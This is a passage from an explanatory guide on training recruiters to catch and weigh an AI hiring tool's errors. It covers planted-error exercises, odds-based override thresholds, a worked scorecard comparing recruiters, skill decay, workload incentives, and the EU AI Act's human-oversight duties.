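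**Planted errors.** The trainer changes some of the AI's recommendations in a second practice set, so that a few good candidates rank low and a few unsuitable ones rank high. Afterwards the recruiter reviews the errors she missed. Kupfer and colleagues suggest also planting errors in the working system and pointing out those that people overlook. In live hiring, the planted errors should involve only fictitious candidates, since otherwise a real applicant could lose a job because of a training exercise.

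Too many planted errors could teach recruiters to ignore the AI, because anyone who ignores it will look good on a test made up of its mistakes. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an art task in which an AI gave non-experts misleading advice on five items and correct advice on 19. Their accuracy on the five was 34%, compared with a baseline of 51%. The people who best resisted the misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 items where the AI was right (a rank correlation of −0.42).

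Recruiters in earlier experiments already rejected too much good advice from AI, so a course built only around AI errors could lead them to reject even more of it. The trainer should tell them that the error rate in the exercise is artificially high. The exercise should also include recommendations that look wrong but are right, such as a high rank for a self-taught bookkeeper who went on to do excellent work.

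Suppose 20% of the tool's rejections are wrong, so the odds that any one is wrong are 1 to 4. If wrongly rejecting a candidate is as bad as wrongly accepting one, the recruiter should override a rejection only when she has evidence that is more than four times as common among wrongly rejected candidates as among rightly rejected ones.

If 40% of the wrongly rejected accountants have a foreign certificate, compared with 5% of the rightly rejected ones, the certificate is eight times as common among the wrongly rejected. It therefore raises the odds that a rejection is wrong from 1:4 to 2:1, or about 67%, and she should override the rejection. If 60% of the wrongly rejected make a good impression on the phone, compared with 40% of the rightly rejected, a good impression raises the odds only to 1.5:4, or 27%. If the tool improved until 5% of its rejections were wrong, she would need evidence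 19 times as common among the wrongly rejected to override one, and the certificate would no longer be enough.

A recruiter won't do this calculation for every file, and the firm will have only rough figures from its practice sets and override log. But working through a few examples shows why a pleasant phone call should rarely outweigh a good tool, and why the balance between the two changes when the firm buys a better tool.

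To give recruiters continuing feedback when outcomes are late or missing, a firm can add five files with known outcomes to each recruiter's weekly pile. She knows that some of these files are there, but not which ones they are. After 40 weeks she has judged 200. Berger and colleagues' comparison of studies with and without feedback supports this practice only indirectly.

### One recruiter's scorecard

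Suppose the tool was right about 160 of those 200 candidates and wrong about 40. The first column of figures shows how a recruiter did with the tool's recommendations, and the second shows how a colleague did when judging the same files.

| | Recruiter | Colleague | Recruiter after a course on AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 134 of 200 (67%) |
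| Wrong recommendations she caught | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Right recommendations she overturned | 24 of 160 (15%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 40 of 160 (25%) |
| Override accuracy | 16 of 40 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 26 of 66 (39%) |
| Right decisions | 152 (76%) | 168 (84%) | 146 (73%) |

Both women agreed with the tool 80% of the time, but the recruiter made eight fewer right decisions than the tool would have made alone, and her colleague made eight more. The agreement rate doesn't show this difference because it counts accepting a wrong recommendation the same as accepting a right one. A manager who sees only the 80% might suspect the recruiter of accepting recommendations without checking them and tell her to be more sceptical, although she overturned 24 recommendations that were right.

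The last column shows what could happen if she followed that advice. She catches 26 of the tool's errors instead of 16, but she also overturns 40 correct recommendations instead of 24, so she makes six fewer right decisions than before. If the course were judged only by the errors she catches, it would look like a great success.

The firm can tell whether a recruiter gains from the tool only by comparing her results with and without it. If she gets 140 of the 200 right alone, her 152 with the tool is augmentation but not complementarity, because she improves on her own result without beating the tool's. If her colleague gets 150 right alone, her 168 is both, since it beats her own result and the tool's. The scorecard should therefore include each recruiter's unaided ratings, which the firm already has if recruiters rate candidates before they see the tool's score.

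Two hundred files leave a lot of uncertainty about one person. The recruiter caught 40% of the errors, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 55%, and the difference between her override accuracy and her colleague's could be chance. Basing pay on these figures would be unfair, but they are good enough for a private conversation about which files she got wrong and why. The firm can judge the training by pooling the whole team's results.

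### New and experienced recruiters

Experience seems to protect people from some bad advice from AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with about 76% of the other participants'. Wrong suggestions still misled both groups, and when the AI gave its reasoning in writing, the tutors were no longer significantly better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, reports that people without expertise rely on AI more, especially when the task is complex.

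This protection may also lead experts to miss good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* also covers a professional dermatology task. When the AI was wrong, participants in that task kept their own right answers 85% of the time, compared with 67% in the art task. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art task. The tasks were different, so expertise may not explain the gap, but the gap fits Dell'Acqua's tentative finding that experienced recruiters gained less from good tools.

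The evidence on recruiters is mixed, and experience didn't protect the French recruiters from an algorithm's wrong advice. A firm would do better to base training on each recruiter's scorecard than on years in the job. Recruiters who accept too many of the tool's recommendations need practice in judging candidates and spotting the tool's typical errors. Those who reject too many need to see how many correct recommendations they overturned.

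### Skills that fade

A recruiter can catch the AI's errors only if she can still judge candidates without it. In interviews with Surati and colleagues, recruiters described losing the habit of working without AI. One no longer wanted to read resumes by hand and compared doing so to reading a book. Another, who used AI to write screening questions about technologies she didn't know, said she was "just reading from a prompter" and would have learned more from proper training. The problem seemed worst among junior recruiters. One with a year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it.

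AI also helped some recruiters learn. One had ChatGPT explain the spreadsheet formulas it wrote for her until she could write one herself. She may have learned when others didn't because she used AI to understand the task rather than to avoid it.

These findings are all self-reported. Surati and colleagues didn't measure anyone's skill, and the table of participants lists only two people with two years' experience or less. Still, the risk is plausible enough to justify a simple precaution. New recruiters could screen without AI for their first few months, with feedback, so that they learn to judge candidates themselves before using it. After that, the firm could hide the AI's score on a random tenth of files, as the previous section suggested, and track how well recruiters judge those files.

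That check works only for a team. Detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 70% to 60% takes about 350 files with known outcomes in each period, or 35 from each of ten recruiters.

Recruiters can also forget parts of the job that the AI never does. A recruiting manager who used an excellent AI-written guide to prepare for an interview told HIIG they almost forgot to ask what the candidate wanted from a new employer, because the AI hadn't suggested it. Recruiters could guard against this by writing their own questions before asking the AI for any, though nobody seems to have tested it.

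### Whether workload and incentives matter more

An obvious objection is that recruiters know they should check but don't have the time. Suppose a recruiter has four hours for the 141 applications in the first section's example. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check 48 of them, about a third, and no course will give her time to check the other 93.

Much of the research supports this objection. Complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks competing for their attention, which a course doesn't change. Recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study described company targets for using more AI, and coworkers who filled vacancies faster. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, people over-rely on AI less when the right answer is worth enough to them. A recruiter whose bonus depends on how quickly she fills vacancies has little reason to look for good candidates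 near the bottom of the list.

Incentives can also make people reject good advice, as they seem to have done in Almog's experiment with freelancers. So a firm should first stop rewarding speed alone and give recruiters time to check. Training then helps them use that time well. If the recruiter knows that the tool misreads foreign certificates and career breaks, she can spend her 48 checks on those files instead of on the first 48. No experiment seems to compare extra time with extra training for recruiters, so we can only guess which helps more. Extra time could even do harm if a recruiter tends to overturn good recommendations.

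### What the law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July, changed the AI Act's rules on AI training. It softened the duty on AI literacy and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for recruitment, as the law firm Shumaker notes in *EU AI Act* (2026). In the table, a provider is the company that develops the tool, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it, such as an employer.

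| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Start date for recruitment tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, softened in July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers | A system that people can effectively oversee | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployers | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 |

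In December 2026, only Article 4 applies. It covers every AI system, including a chatbot that a recruiter uses to summarise resumes. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support it, suited to the staff's knowledge and the people affected, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that the law prescribes no format and requires no certificate. The regulator recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if somebody is harmed.

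Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's combined text of the Act, includes Article 14 in full. Under that article, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Employers will need some of these figures for the first part of the programme, although a vendor's figures may not hold for an employer's own applicants.

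SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) gives the employer's duty, as first enacted, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a recruiter trained to spot errors still can't oversee the system if her manager doesn't let her depart from its ranking.

These duties may not apply to many tools for years. For a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that buys a screening tool in 2026 might therefore have no duty under Article 26 until the vendor redesigns it.

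*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer recognises automation bias. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, even though under-reliance reduced recruiters' accuracy more in several of the experiments. An employer that trained its staff only to resist the AI might therefore satisfy an inspector and still choose worse candidates.

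American rules on AI hiring tend to focus more on the tool than on the person using it. For example, an employer could meet the audit and notice requirements of New York City's Local Law 144 without training any recruiters.
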